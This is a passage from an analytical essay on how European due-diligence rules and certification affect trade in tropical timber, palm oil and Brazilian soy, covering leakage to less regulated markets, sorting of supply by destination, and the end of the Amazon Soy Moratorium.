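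The study uses monthly data from 2001 to 2019 and analyses each trade route separately, for example sawn tropical hardwood from Cameroon to Germany. It estimates how the price of that wood moved with the price of American oak imported by Germany before March 2013, then uses this relationship to predict the later price of the tropical wood. It treats a persistent gap between the predicted and actual prices as the effect of the Regulation. It then repeats the analysis for the weight of imports.

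Tropical timber prices rose significantly on 20 of the 28 routes where tropical and oak prices had moved together closely enough to compare. The increases ranged from 4% for Cameroonian wood in Portugal to 83% for Malaysian wood in Germany. Prices fell on two routes and showed no clear change on six.

The results for quantities are more mixed. Imports fell relative to oak on 16 of the 37 usable routes, rose on eight and did not clearly change on 13. Germany bought less from Cameroon, France less from Cameroon and Ghana, and Portugal less from Brazil and Cameroon. British, Dutch and Spanish imports from Cameroon did not change significantly. Four of the eight increases were in Belgium, on routes that carry a lot of wood. Suppliers with a partnership agreement did no better or worse than the others.

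A building slump lowers both prices and quantities, so it cannot explain why tropical hardwood became scarcer and more expensive. Something was restricting the supply that reached Europe. The Regulation could explain this, but so could Asian buyers outbidding Europeans for the same wood, and the method counts any lasting change after March 2013 as an effect of the Regulation. The comparison with oak also exaggerates the fall in tropical quantities if the Regulation led importers to replace tropical wood with oak, because oak imports would then have risen.

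Surveys of importers provide evidence of their motives. Storck and Oliver (2020), in *FLEGT VPA Partners in EU Timber Trade 2019*, report interviews with 109 European companies for the FLEGT Independent Market Monitor, an EU-funded project that tracks this trade. In the interviews, 38% said the Regulation had led them to reduce the share of tropical wood in their imports, and 2% said it had led them to increase it. The year before, the figures were 35% and zero. Many had switched to temperate hardwood, treated softwood or materials other than wood. Importers may overstate the harm done by paperwork they dislike, but the share reporting a reduction is too large to dismiss easily.

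So substitution is partly an effect of the Regulation, as well as a rival explanation to it. A company that replaces Cameroonian hardwood with American oak has complied with the law without finding out whether the Cameroonian wood was legal, so honest suppliers lose business along with dishonest ones.

Some companies told the Monitor that they had stopped importing certain products and now bought them from specialist importers within the EU. This may help explain Belgium's rising imports. If a French firm lets a Belgian specialist handle the import documents, French imports from Africa fall and Belgian imports rise, though the wood may still be used in France. Part of the fall in imports elsewhere in Europe would then be a shift between EU importers.

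Licences were supposed to make legal tropical wood easier to buy. Indonesia was the only country issuing them in 2019, and almost 80% of respondents agreed that the licences made importing Indonesian wood easier than ordinary due diligence did. But 83% said the licences had not changed the share of tropical wood they imported.

None of this shows how much illegal logging stopped, because the wood that Europe no longer bought may have gone to less regulated markets, either abroad or in the country where it was logged. The Joint Research Centre study makes the same point.

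Storck and Oliver calculate that 66.5% of the world's tropical wood exports by value in 2019 went to countries with rules against illegal timber, which left about a third for less demanding markets. The regulated share was up from 62.2% in 2018, mainly because China imported less and the United States imported more, especially from Vietnam, rather than because of new laws. Measuring by value also gives furniture a lot of weight. For the five African countries that were implementing agreements with the EU, the regulated share was 53%, so almost half of their exports went to countries without such rules.

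### China as buyer and workshop

China was the largest of those buyers, but it isn't a wholly separate market, because it re-exports much of the wood as finished goods. Kaplinsky and colleagues found that China's share of world furniture exports grew from 2.7% in 1992 to 24.7% in 2008. In 2019 China was the EU's largest outside supplier of wood products. Excluding those identified as tropical hardwood, its sales to the EU were $6.3 billion, about a third of the EU's imports of wood products.

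European law can therefore affect logs that no European importer handles. If a Chinese mill wants to sell plywood in Hamburg, the German importer has to ask where the logs came from, and the mill has to ask its supplier in Congo. This could stop exporters from sending all their undocumented logs to China.

In practice the pressure is weaker, because a mill can use documented logs for plywood sold to Europe and the cheapest logs for plywood sold in China. Masiero and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese customers bought about 83% of the country's plywood. If a typical mill exported the other 17%, switching entirely to legal logs would save it money only if keeping them separate cost almost five times as much per log as complying. The real threshold is higher, because some of those exports go to less demanding countries.

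The Regulation also favoured processing, because it covered logs and plywood but not chairs or printed books. A European importer had to investigate an undocumented log, but could buy a chair made from the same log without asking anything. In 2003, consultants assessing the EU's plans had warned that timber would go to less strict countries and return to Europe as finished goods. Long supply chains make even covered products harder to check, because the layers in a single sheet of plywood may come from several countries.

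### Russian wood after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU sanctions shut out Russian timber regardless of its quality or legality. In one respect, the sanctions are a cleaner test than the Timber Regulation, because no company could make the wood acceptable with better honest paperwork.

A good deal of Russian timber seems to have entered the EU anyway. Canby (2025), in *New Opportunities for US Timber Producers Undermined by Illegal Trade from Russia*, reports that more than €1.5 billion worth had come in since June 2022 through countries such as China, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Georgia. Traders often mislabel Russian birch as American birch, which is easy because related species grow in both countries. The figures are rough and come largely from Earthsight, which investigates environmental crime. Earthsight puts the flow of plywood alone at more than 700 cubic metres a day, which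 would add up to about 650,000 cubic metres over the whole period, but Canby gives only 500,000 for all timber products.

If the €1.5 billion figure is about right, the smuggling comes to some €600 million a year. In 2019 the EU imported $4.25 billion of wood products from Russia and other former Soviet countries, so the smuggled wood may equal roughly 15% of the old trade. The sanctions would then have kept most of the wood out of Europe. These figures don't show how much Russia sold elsewhere and how much it stopped cutting. Traders in a less demanding market sold the smuggled wood on to Europe under a false label, so it was not simply diverted to that market.

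## Why does certified palm oil go to Europe and so little of it to India and China?

About a fifth of the world's palm oil comes from RSPO-certified plantations, and that share has barely changed in a decade. Dialogue Earth's *Certification makes palm oil pricier, so why aren’t producers benefiting from it?* says it had stayed around 19% since 2014, and RSPO puts it at 20.1% for 2024. World output grew over those years, and certified tonnage grew at about the same rate.

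Buyers who insist on certification are much more concentrated than the plantations. The table combines Dialogue Earth's figures for 2019 with RSPO's for 2024. RSPO's summary includes no figure for India.

| Market | Share of palm oil used as certified | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, excluding biofuel | over 90% | 2024 |
| North America | over 90% | 2024 |
| China | 4% | 2019 |
| China | 11.7% | 2024 |
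| India | 3% | 2019 |
| World | 13.1% | 2024 |

The European figure makes Europe look better than it should because it leaves out biofuel, which accounted for 65% of the EU's palm oil imports when Dialogue Earth reported on it. Palm oil for fuel usually has a different certificate, from the International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC) scheme.

China is using more certified palm oil, but the increase is smaller than the rise in its certified share suggests. UkrAgroConsult's *RSPO focuses on expanding palm oil partnerships in China, Africa, Middle East* reports that China used nearly 500,000 tonnes of certified oil in 2023, or 8.7% of its consumption. RSPO's figure for 2024 is about 550,000 tonnes. Certified tonnage rose by roughly a tenth, while the certified share rose by a third. The two reports imply that China's total use of palm oil fell by about a million tonnes between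 2023 and 2024.

RSPO's *Certified sustainable palm oil market share signals potential for 40* (2026) says that 16.2 million tonnes of certified oil "were sold" in 2025. Certified growers produced exactly that amount in 2024, when buyers used only 10.1 million tonnes as certified. Sales probably didn't jump by 60% in a year, so the figure seems to be production.

### Three cents a kilo

*Emerging markets and private governance* (Schleifer and Sun, 2018) compares China and India using more than 50 interviews and informal conversations, most of them between 2015 and 2017. One interviewee put the price gap between certified and ordinary palm oil at $30 to $50 a tonne.

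That price gap matters more for cooking oil than for shampoo. Crude palm oil cost between $530 and $1,000 a tonne in the five years before Dialogue Earth's report, so the gap adds roughly 3–9% to the price of a bag of cooking oil. Gerard Rijk, an analyst at the Dutch consultancy Profundo, told Dialogue Earth that Procter & Gamble could pay for best-in-class checks on its palm oil by raising the price of Head & Shoulders shampoo by 0.12%.

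India buys palm oil mostly for cooking. About 90% of the palm oil it imported went into food, according to Schleifer and Sun, and shops sold 89% of edible oil loose and unbranded. People called palm oil "poor man's cooking oil". In 2012 supermarkets and other organised retailers made only 8% of India's retail sales. These figures are old, and packaged oil may have gained ground since, but at the time most cooking oil had no label that could carry a certificate, and campaigners had few brands to target.

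India imported about 10 million tonnes of palm oil in 2016. At a premium of $30 to $50 a tonne, certified oil for the whole country would have cost an extra $300–500 million a year. The head of the Solvent Extractors' Association of India, the main trade body, said Europeans could afford this but Indians who struggled to buy food would be reluctant to pay it. He suggested that Indonesia and Malaysia lower their export taxes on certified oil instead.

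His argument is weaker than it sounds, because $30 to $50 is the price of physically certified oil. Dialogue Earth cites research by WWF Indonesia and Proforest, a British organisation, which in 2019 found much lower premiums for the looser tracking models:

- $25–30 a tonne for identity preserved or segregated oil
- $6–17 for mass balance
- $2.50–3.50 for book-and-claim credits

At that last price, credits for all of India's imports would have cost $25–35 million a year. Buying that many would have raised the price, but a company could have covered a few thousand tonnes for less than 1% of the oil's cost, and hardly any did. Poverty explains why Indian households didn't demand certified oil, but the fact that companies bought so few credits, even when they were cheap, suggests that they were under little pressure to do so.

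The same premiums help explain why buyers find certification too expensive while growers find it unrewarding. A credit involves no separate tanks or ships, so its price is close to what certification itself is worth to a grower. Buyers of segregated oil pay about $20 more than the credit price, and most of that probably goes on keeping the oil separate from uncertified oil. The WWF and Proforest research found that complying with RSPO's standard usually cost more than the premium. Indonesian smallholders paid the equivalent of $8–12 a tonne to get certified, and selling credits barely covered that.

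China's tariff probably does little to discourage importers from buying certified palm oil. The rate is 9% with or without a certificate, so it raises the $30 premium for segregated oil to only about $33. Exempting certified oil could encourage importers to buy it. At $700 a tonne, an exemption would save them $63 a tonne, more than twice the premium. Supporters of certification have asked for lower tariffs, but Sun (2022), in *Certifying China*, found no Chinese agency interested in pursuing the idea. China grows no oil palm, so it would be paying to protect forests in other countries.

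### Why China moved ahead of India

RSPO expected India to be the easier market. Its 2020 targets were for certified oil to make up 30% of India's palm oil imports and 10% of China's. India was still at 3% in 2019, while China passed 10% a few years late.

Schleifer and Sun attribute much of the difference to what each country makes from palm oil. About three quarters of China's imports went into processed food such as instant noodles, ice cream and fried snacks, and much of the rest into soap and other chemicals. Companies with reputations to protect make many of these products and sell them in supermarkets. The contrast is less clear in Sun's later breakdown, where about 30% of China's palm oil went into blended cooking oil, though this still differs from loose oil sold at a market stall.

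The Chinese and Indian governments also treated certification differently. From 2008, RSPO sought support from CFNA, the trade association for China's food importers and exporters, which answers to the Ministry of Commerce. In 2013 CFNA signed an agreement to promote certified oil. It couldn't make anyone buy the oil, but Chinese companies took its advice as a hint of future policy. India's government regarded private standards as trade barriers and was more interested in growing oil palm at home.

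Pressure from campaigners was weak in both India and China compared with Europe, where it had pushed brands into certification, so it doesn't explain why China did better than India. Greenpeace India published a report in 2012 on the link between Indian frying oil and Indonesian forests, and in 2015 the Indian government froze the group's assets. Chinese activists had even less room to shame companies.

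Schleifer and Sun compare only two countries, which differ in several ways, so they can't tell how much each factor contributed. China also had an unusual, temporary obstacle. Until about 2014, some private traders imported palm oil mainly as collateral for bank loans, then sold it at a discount to raise cash for other investments. For several years this kept the Chinese price below the cost of importing, which left no room for a premium on certified oil. After a fraud case, regulators tightened the rules on such loans, and most of these traders left the market.

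Western customers have little influence over palm oil buyers in India and China, because almost all the palm oil these countries import ends up with their own consumers. Timber is different, since China turns imported logs into plywood for Europe, which gives European importers some influence over Chinese mills. Schleifer argues more generally in *Private governance undermined* that certification relies on big Western brands, which have less influence when developing countries trade with one another.

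### One company, two standards

Some of the companies that buy certified oil for Europe buy uncertified oil for other customers. Beltek, a noodle maker in Huizhou, was the first company in China to hold an RSPO supply chain certificate. It sold noodles in China, the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Sun reports that 22% of Beltek's palm oil came from certified plantations in 2013, and that the company bought this oil to meet the requirements of foreign markets.

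Walmart and Carrefour promised to use only sustainable palm oil in their own-brand products by the end of 2015. Both reported that their Chinese business accounted for 1% of the certified oil they bought worldwide in 2016. Their Chinese stores may have sold few own-brand products containing palm oil, but both retailers gave priority to their home regions.

The same thing happens inside Europe. Dutch food companies processed about 435,000 tonnes of palm oil in 2024, of which 363,000 were certified. According to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Share of sustainable palm oil rises to 83.5 percent*, the industry's palm oil alliance says the rest mainly goes into products for export outside Europe, where fewer customers ask for certified oil. Handling two kinds of oil is evidently not inconvenient enough to make the Dutch industry convert the last sixth.

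The chocolate company Mars is the best counterexample, because by the end of 2013 it bought only certified palm oil for all its factories, including those in China. It used mass balance, which spared it the cost of a separate supply chain, and palm oil is a small part of the cost of a chocolate bar. A firm that sells cooking oil would find this policy much harder to copy.

State ownership can partly replace consumer pressure. COFCO, China's largest agricultural trader, started buying certified oil in 2013, and its chairman said at the 2015 Paris climate summit that it would not buy products from deforested areas. Sun thinks its managers, who are also government officials, wanted to support national policy. But COFCO's purchases of certified oil were still very small in 2016, which Sun attributes mainly to the premium.

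### Where the surplus goes

Europe now consumes less than 5% of the world's palm oil, according to *A new role for Europe in sustainable palm oil?* by Spencer and Meulensteen, directors at IDH, an organisation that works with companies on sustainable trade. Certified plantations grow four times as much as Europe consumes, so European demand alone is far too small to force growers to convert to certified production.

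Buyers worldwide used 10.1 million tonnes of certified palm oil in 2024, including credits. Another 6.1 million tonnes had no buyer who wanted the RSPO certificate, so demand could have grown by 60% before the supply ran out.

Growers sell surplus certified oil as ordinary oil at the ordinary price. Some of it presumably reaches India, where RSPO's consumption figures count it as uncertified. Uptake figures record who paid for a certification claim, so they can't be used to trace which forests a country's cooking oil came from.

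Dialogue Earth fairly objects that not all of this oil is unsold. Much of it also has an ISCC certificate, and growers sell it to European biofuel makers, who do require a standard. But these sales can't account for the whole surplus. In 2021/22 the EU imported 5.2 million tonnes of palm oil, more than it has imported recently. If 65% of that went into fuel, all of it from RSPO plantations, biofuel would have used 3.4 million tonnes of the surplus and left 2.7 million.

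Credit prices also point to a surplus. RSPO's *Impact Update 2025* (2025) reports that the average price of a palm oil credit from independent smallholders fell from about $17 in 2018 to $9.50 in 2024. The 2024 price is within the range of what certification costs those farmers.

Demand has nearly caught up with supply for certified palm kernel oil, which comes from the same fruit as palm oil. The fruit yields much less kernel oil, and manufacturers use it in soap and cosmetics, which are often branded. In 2024 growers sold 89% of their certified kernel oil as certified. The smallholder credit for it cost $139, up from $56 in 2018, though it had been higher in 2023. A farmer with a single certificate therefore earns a large premium on kernel oil and very little on palm oil. The threshold test predicts roughly this, although the price of kernel oil credits began to climb before all the supply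 was sold.

If India imported 10 million tonnes of palm oil, as it did in 2016, and finally reached RSPO's 30% target, worldwide demand for certified oil would rise to about 13 million tonnes, still well below the 16.2 million that growers already produce. If China then switched completely, demand would reach about 17 million and some growers would have to convert to certified production. Khor Yu Leng, an economist who worked on the WWF and Proforest research, similarly told Dialogue Earth that she expected a shortage, a higher premium and then new supply if large Chinese or Japanese consumer goods companies started buying certified oil.

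Growers can have other reasons to get certified. Robert Hii, who runs the website CSPO Watch, says some large listed growers do so at a loss because a scandal could hurt their share price. Such a company may change how it farms even if no customer pays it to. Other growers certify in the hope of Western orders that never arrive, and they have good reason to drop certification.

Certification also excludes farmers who can't handle the paperwork. Independent smallholders farm more than a third of the oil palm land in Malaysia and Indonesia but produced only around 8% of RSPO-certified oil in 2024. Many of them have probably not cleared any forest recently, but their oil goes to less demanding markets because they can't afford to prove that.

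### Refiners that screen every supplier

India's 3% would be much less worrying if its suppliers refused oil from cleared forest anyway, as some have promised to do. Wilmar, a Singapore company that owns plantations across Indonesia and Malaysia, is the largest refiner of edible oil in China. In 2013 it adopted a policy of "No Deforestation, No Peat, and No Exploitation" (NDPE), after campaigners had criticised it for years and complained to the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, which had financed its plantations.

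An NDPE policy applies to everything a company trades, whoever buys it. If a refiner finds that an estate is clearing forest, it stops buying that estate's oil, including oil it would have sold in Mumbai. The Indian customer pays no premium and may never hear of the policy. By contrast, Sun found that Wilmar, which supports certification, had set no target for certified sales in China and required nothing of its Chinese buyers, so they got certified oil only if they asked for it.

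This makes refiners a promising place to apply pressure. Fewer than ten traders controlled more than half of China's supply, and about 40 companies controlled 70–80% of India's. RSPO's members, many of which also sell uncertified oil, handled 76.8% of the palm oil consumed worldwide in 2024. Membership does not commit a company to NDPE, but the figure shows how much oil a rule could reach if all the large traders enforced it.

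Even wide coverage may not protect forests. A no-deforestation rule accepts oil from plantations on land cleared long ago, and most palm oil comes from such land. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3% of the world's palm oil comes from newly cleared forest and that refiners with enforced NDPE policies buy 85% of all palm oil. The refiners that buy the other 15% could take all the oil from newly cleared land, while the NDPE refiners bought only from old plantations. No one would have to change their plans, so high coverage doesn't by itself show that forests are safer.

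Two things make that swap harder than it is for certified oil. Palm fruit spoils quickly, so a new estate needs a nearby mill that sells to a refiner without a policy, and many districts may not have one. The rule also deters clearing much more if the refiner applies it to the supplier's whole corporate group, because a company with 100,000 hectares of old plantations would then risk its sales from all of them by clearing another 1,000. A refiner that avoids only the new estate's oil gives the company little reason to stop.

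Spencer and Meulensteen write that palm-related deforestation has fallen "massively". They credit pressure from international buyers and stronger enforcement of forest law by the Indonesian and Malaysian governments, but give no figures and don't try to separate the two effects. If enforcement caused most of the decline, we can't infer much from it about whether buyers can protect forests when other customers will buy palm oil however it was produced. A better test would compare clearing by companies that sell to NDPE refiners with clearing by similar companies in the same provinces that don't.

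Exports to markets with few requirements are growing. According to Indonesian Palm Oil Association figures reported in APSN (2026), exports to Africa rose by 991,000 tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any destination and equal to more than a quarter of the EU's total palm oil imports. Exports to China rose by 644,000 tonnes, to Bangladesh by 503,000 and to Pakistan by 214,000. Some of this oil will have passed through refiners with NDPE policies, so not all of it avoided those policies.

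Indonesia has also created a large domestic market by requiring fuel companies to blend palm-based biodiesel into ordinary diesel. The rule does not require RSPO certification, and demand rises whenever the government raises the blend, regardless of what European consumers want. Large exporters with NDPE policies also make biodiesel, and they would violate those policies if they made it with oil from cleared forest. But a refiner that sells only to the domestic fuel market does not risk losing foreign customers by using such oil.

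## What happened to soy, and did sorting by destination cancel the forest savings?

Soy traders in the Brazilian Amazon came closer than palm oil refiners to setting a rule that no supplier could avoid. For almost twenty years, the companies that bought about 90% of the region's soy refused beans from newly cleared land, wherever they planned to sell them. A farmer who couldn't sell beans to Europe couldn't easily sell them to China instead, because mostly the same companies supplied both. Traders had no common rule outside the Amazon, and most soy from the agricultural frontier went to Asia or stayed in Brazil.

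### One rule for every customer

In 2006 a Greenpeace campaign linked soy to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. The campaign nearly set off a boycott by large buyers, especially in Europe, according to Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk*. Traders responded with the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a voluntary promise not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date, later set at July 2008. They meant the pact to be temporary, but extended it several times and made it indefinite in 2016.

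Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* (2026) describes how the moratorium was enforced. Monitors compared satellite images with the government's farm registry to find new clearings. Traders had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year.

The rule applied to whole farms, so a farmer who planted soy on newly cleared land could no longer sell these traders soy from his old fields either. This deterred clearing in the same way as a palm oil refiner's rule that covers a supplier's whole corporate group. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, list the farm-level rule and the participation of nearly all traders among the reasons the pact worked.

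The pact restricted only soy. A rancher could still clear forest for cattle and sell the beef, and a soy farmer could expand onto old pasture.

### How much forest did it save?

Before the pact, nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon directly replaced forest. Rausch and colleagues report that this share fell to almost nothing while the region's soy area more than tripled. Farmers had plenty of other land to use, because people had cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares before the cut-off date.

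Brazil's government also improved its forest policies in those years, so the trend alone doesn't show what the pact achieved. Rausch and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that tries to isolate the pact's effect. It puts the reduction in deforestation at 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, in areas at risk of soy expansion during the pact's first ten years. Some of the forest saved lay outside soy farms. People often clear land in the hope of selling it later, and land that can never supply the main soy traders is worth less.

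The earlier threshold test would not have predicted such a large effect. Almost all the soy grown in the Amazon in 2006 came from land that met the new rule, so traders could have kept their promise by reshuffling supplies. Traders outside the pact, who handled 10% of the trade, could have bought any soy from newly cleared land.

Soy expansion made that outlet too small. Suppose the soy area grew from 100 units to 300 and 30% of the new fields came from forest, roughly the same share as before. Those fields would produce 60 units of forbidden soy. Buyers outside the pact would handle only 30 units in total, so half of the forbidden soy would have no buyer even if they bought nothing else. Farmers also need a buyer within reach, and many probably had only pact members nearby.

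### Half the savings leaked, but mostly within Brazil

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much clearing the pact pushed elsewhere. It uses a model of world trade in which farmers, ranchers and foresters compete for land, with Brazil divided into its natural regions. It simulates 2011 to 2016 with and without the pact and compares the forest left standing.

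Villoria and colleagues use export shares to judge where traders have enough power over local farmers. In their main results, they treat a municipality as covered if companies in the pact bought at least 75% of its soy exports. The model then blocks all conversion of forest to farmland there, including for cattle, which is stricter than the pact itself. It imposes no restriction in municipalities below 75%.

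On these assumptions, the pact prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the places it covered, but 53% of that clearing moved elsewhere in Brazil. About 104,000 hectares went to other parts of the Amazon, 67,000 to the Cerrado (the savannah south and east of the Amazon), and 44,000 to the rest of the country. Another 3% or so moved abroad, leaving a net saving of about 180,000 hectares worldwide.

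The gross figure is 82,000 hectares a year, less than half the average implied by the earlier estimate of 1.8 million hectares in a decade. Villoria and colleagues note that it is close to that estimate's lower bound of about 90,000 hectares a year. The size of the saving is therefore quite uncertain, but it seems clear that the pact saved some forest even after leakage.

Little clearing moved abroad because American farmers made up most of the lost production on land they already farmed. American farmers compete with Brazilians for Chinese customers, while Bolivia and Paraguay sell mainly to other markets. Some American prairie or wetland may have been damaged, but the model's leakage figures would not show it because they count only forest. Villoria and colleagues used no data after 2017, to avoid disruption from the US-China trade war. If tariffs kept American beans out of China, more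 of the replacement soy might come from South America, and leakage into its forests could be higher.

None of this leakage depends on traders sorting beans by destination.

### Who buys from the frontier?

Such sorting is easier to see in data for all of Brazil. Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor combined trade records with interviews of farmers, traders, industry associations and campaigners. They conducted more than 120 interviews in Brazil and 32 in France, Germany and Belgium between 2017 and 2022.

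Their trade records come from Trase, a research initiative that links soy exports to the municipalities where the beans grew. Trase also estimates each buyer's exposure to deforestation by taking the area of native vegetation that became soy fields within five years in a municipality and dividing it among the buyers of that municipality's soy. The table compares each country's exposure in 2020 with its share of the world's purchases of RTRS-certified soy in 2022.

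| Buyer | Brazilian soy bought, million tonnes | Hectares of clearing per 100,000 tonnes | Share of certified purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 53.2 | 445 | 0.02% |
| Brazil | 23.9 | 395 | not given |
| Spain | 2.6 | 334 | 0.13% |
| France | 2.0 | 258 | 1.75% |
| Thailand | 4.1 | 253 | 0.38% |
| Germany | 1.5 | 201 | 14.27% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 117 | 21.45% |
| Denmark | 0.2 | 79 | 14.93% |

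China's soy was almost four times as exposed as the Netherlands' and nearly six times as exposed as Denmark's. Spain's exposure was much closer to China's than to Denmark's, so European buyers were not equally demanding. A manager at one trading company said that China had never asked for more than the company already did. Another, who sold to Europe, said of specialised orders, "If they want blue soy, we will give them blue soy."

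The clearest case is ALZ Grãos, a joint venture between the Brazilian company Amaggi, the multinational Louis Dreyfus and the Japanese firm Zen-Noh. It operates in Matopiba, a farming frontier in the Cerrado, and sells all its soy to Asia. Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor report an exposure of 392 hectares per 100,000 tonnes for ALZ, 24 for Amaggi and 0.54 for Louis Dreyfus. Amaggi grows and buys soy mainly in the older farming areas of Mato Grosso and owns a Norwegian importer that specialises in non-GM soy. Louis Dreyfus buys mostly from long-established farms in southern Brazil.

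Both parent companies have made zero-deforestation commitments, but ALZ had published only a loose statement about collaborating on sustainability. Neither parent needs a second silo to serve both kinds of customer, because the frontier beans belong to ALZ, a separate company in a different region. However, both parents had also joined the Amazon Soy Moratorium and accepted the same rule as their competitors there.

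ALZ's exposure was typical of the trade, slightly below the average for China's purchases and about the same as for soy used in Brazil. But its parent companies looked strikingly clean once they handled most of their frontier business through a separate firm.

### What exposure can't tell us

A municipality can contain both fifty-year-old farms and new clearings. Suppose it exports 100,000 tonnes of soy and farmers there have recently converted 400 hectares. Trase's method assigns 100 hectares of exposure to a trader who buys 25,000 tonnes, even if all of it comes from old farms. The method can therefore overstate the exposure of a careful buyer, and it misses any sorting within a municipality.

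Factors other than buyers' standards could also explain the pattern. Thailand bought hardly any certified soy, so its buyers presumably weren't asking for proof of clean production, yet its exposure was slightly lower than France's and well below Spain's. Ports, shipping routes and long-standing contracts can tie a country to particular farming regions. Norway's demand for unmodified beans would have led it to certain suppliers even if nobody there cared about forests.

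The data describe trade in 2020, before the EU adopted its deforestation law, so that law can't have caused the sorting they show. Certification or company promises could have caused it, but testing that would require knowing who bought the frontier soy before those existed. Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor do show that exporters already had separate supply routes they could use when a stricter law arrived.

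Past sorting could also have done only limited damage. If the Netherlands had bought soy as exposed to clearing as China's, its purchases would have been linked to about 13,000 more hectares. For the six European countries that Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor list (the five in the table and Norway), the increase would be about 25,000 hectares. Even if European caution had shifted all of that clearing to China, it would explain only about a tenth of the roughly 237,000 hectares linked to China's purchases. China's total is so high mainly because China buys so much soy, a good deal of it from the frontier.

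### If only Europe asks

Europe could buy only deforestation-free soy without any farmer changing how they farm. Byrne's *Soy sourcing spotlight* quotes Charlotte Williams, a consultant at the British firm 3Keel, who says that Europe consumes about 10% of the world's soy. She adds that, by one estimate, 97% of the soy grown in 2023 came from land not deforested after 2020. In the threshold test, demand is therefore 10% and compliant supply is 97%.

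Williams doesn't name the source of the 97% figure, and it covers all land cleared before the end of 2020, some of it quite recently. But it looks plausible. Villoria and colleagues estimate that 847,000 hectares of the Amazon and Cerrado were cleared for soy between 2011 and 2016, equal to about 2.4% of the 36 million hectares on which Brazil grew soy in 2021/22. The exact figure hardly matters here, because Europe could get clean soy by reshuffling trade even if only 20% of the world's supply complied.

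Villoria and colleagues reach a much more hopeful result for a European rule. The table shows four of their scenarios, all including the Moratorium.

| Companies that refuse soy from new clearings | Clearing avoided before leakage, hectares | Leakage within Brazil | Net saving worldwide, hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Moratorium | 409,000 | 53% | 180,000 |
| The same, and companies with wider pledges across Brazil | 576,000 | 47% | 288,000 |
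| The same as the first row, and all exporters to the EU | 739,000 | 43% | 398,000 |
| The same as the first row, and all exporters to China | 751,000 | 43% | 408,000 |

In Villoria and colleagues' model, a European rule saves almost as much forest as a Chinese one, although in 2017 China took 82% of Brazil's soy exports by value and the EU only 9%. The savings are similar because the researchers assume that any company selling to a regulated market applies the rule to everything it buys in Brazil. Most large traders sell to both China and Europe, so a rule in either market would cover nearly the same companies.

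If traders sorted by destination instead, most of the extra 218,000 hectares that the European rule saves would no longer be saved, though the Moratorium's 180,000 would remain. A municipality counts as covered when companies that follow the rule buy 75% of its exports. The model assumes this includes the beans those companies send to China. Under sorting, only the beans bound for Europe would count, and few municipalities can send 75% of their soy to Europe, which buys 9% of the national total.

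Villoria and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this assumption, and that traders might instead separate their supplies or leave Europe. They defend the assumption by arguing that tracking two kinds of soy within one company is expensive. Traders have struggled to keep genetically modified and unmodified beans apart, and for certified soy they often use mass balance, which lets them mix it with uncertified soy as long as they track the volumes.

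Buying from different regions through different firms, as in the ALZ case, is a cheaper way to sort soy by destination. Byrne also reports that only three of 11 traders in an assessment led by Williams had a deforestation cut-off across their supply chains that matched the EU's date of December 2020. Some traders already had systems to identify purchases that would comply. Williams thought the main danger was that traders would reroute clean soy to Europe and keep buying the rest as before.

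The interviews don't prove that traders would do this under every European rule, because many people in Brazil's soy industry resented the new laws and so had a reason to tell researchers that Europe no longer mattered. Under the Moratorium, large traders did apply one standard to all their customers. But they adopted it together and under threat of a boycott, so no member had to worry that a major competitor would buy the soy it refused. A company that followed a European rule everywhere on its own would not have that protection.

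The evidence from Brazil suggests that sorting is the more realistic assumption for a law that checks only the beans entering Europe. The model's figure of 398,000 hectares better describes the possible gain from a company-wide rule.

### Why the traders left

The Moratorium collapsed even though it had become cheap for farmers to follow. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the pact and in nearby areas outside it. Soy farms across the Amazon had only about 60,000 hectares of forest they could still legally clear, less than 1% of the region's soy area. The researchers therefore suspect that people who profit from opening up new land drove much of the opposition. Farmers' groups and local politicians objected that private companies, many of them foreign, were overriding Brazilian law, which lets Amazon landowners clear 20%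 of their property.

In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law to withdraw tax benefits from companies that joined such agreements. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Lucas Beber, president of the state's soy producers' association, told the Associated Press that the benefits were worth about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year, according to state estimates.

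European buyers could hardly have made up for the lost tax benefits. Brazil exported 108.2 million tonnes of soybeans in 2025, 79% of it to China, according to *Brazil Industry Fights Pesticide Freeze* (The Rio Times, 2026). The EU's share of Brazil's soy exports was 10% in 2023, according to *How to ensure due diligence policies actually tackle deforestation* (Bastos Lima, 2024). If that share still held in 2025, Europeans would have had to pay nearly $70 more for every tonne they bought to replace the lost benefits.

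The traders also faced an antitrust case. According to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, objected that competing companies were agreeing on conditions for buying soy. Near-universal agreement among buyers had made the Moratorium hard to avoid, but it also made the pact look like a cartel. In August 2025 CADE opened proceedings against two trade associations and about 30 companies and ordered them to suspend the pact. The courts soon blocked that order, but the case remained open.

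On 25 December 2025 ABIOVE, the association that represents most of the big traders, gave notice that it would leave the soy moratorium, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). It announced this publicly on 5 January. The companies that left included Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus, Amaggi, Glencore and the Chinese company COFCO. Agência Brasil's *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court then tried to mediate between farmers, industry and environmentalists, but the talks ended in June without agreement. By July the pact's website no longer listed any companies as signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil’s soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

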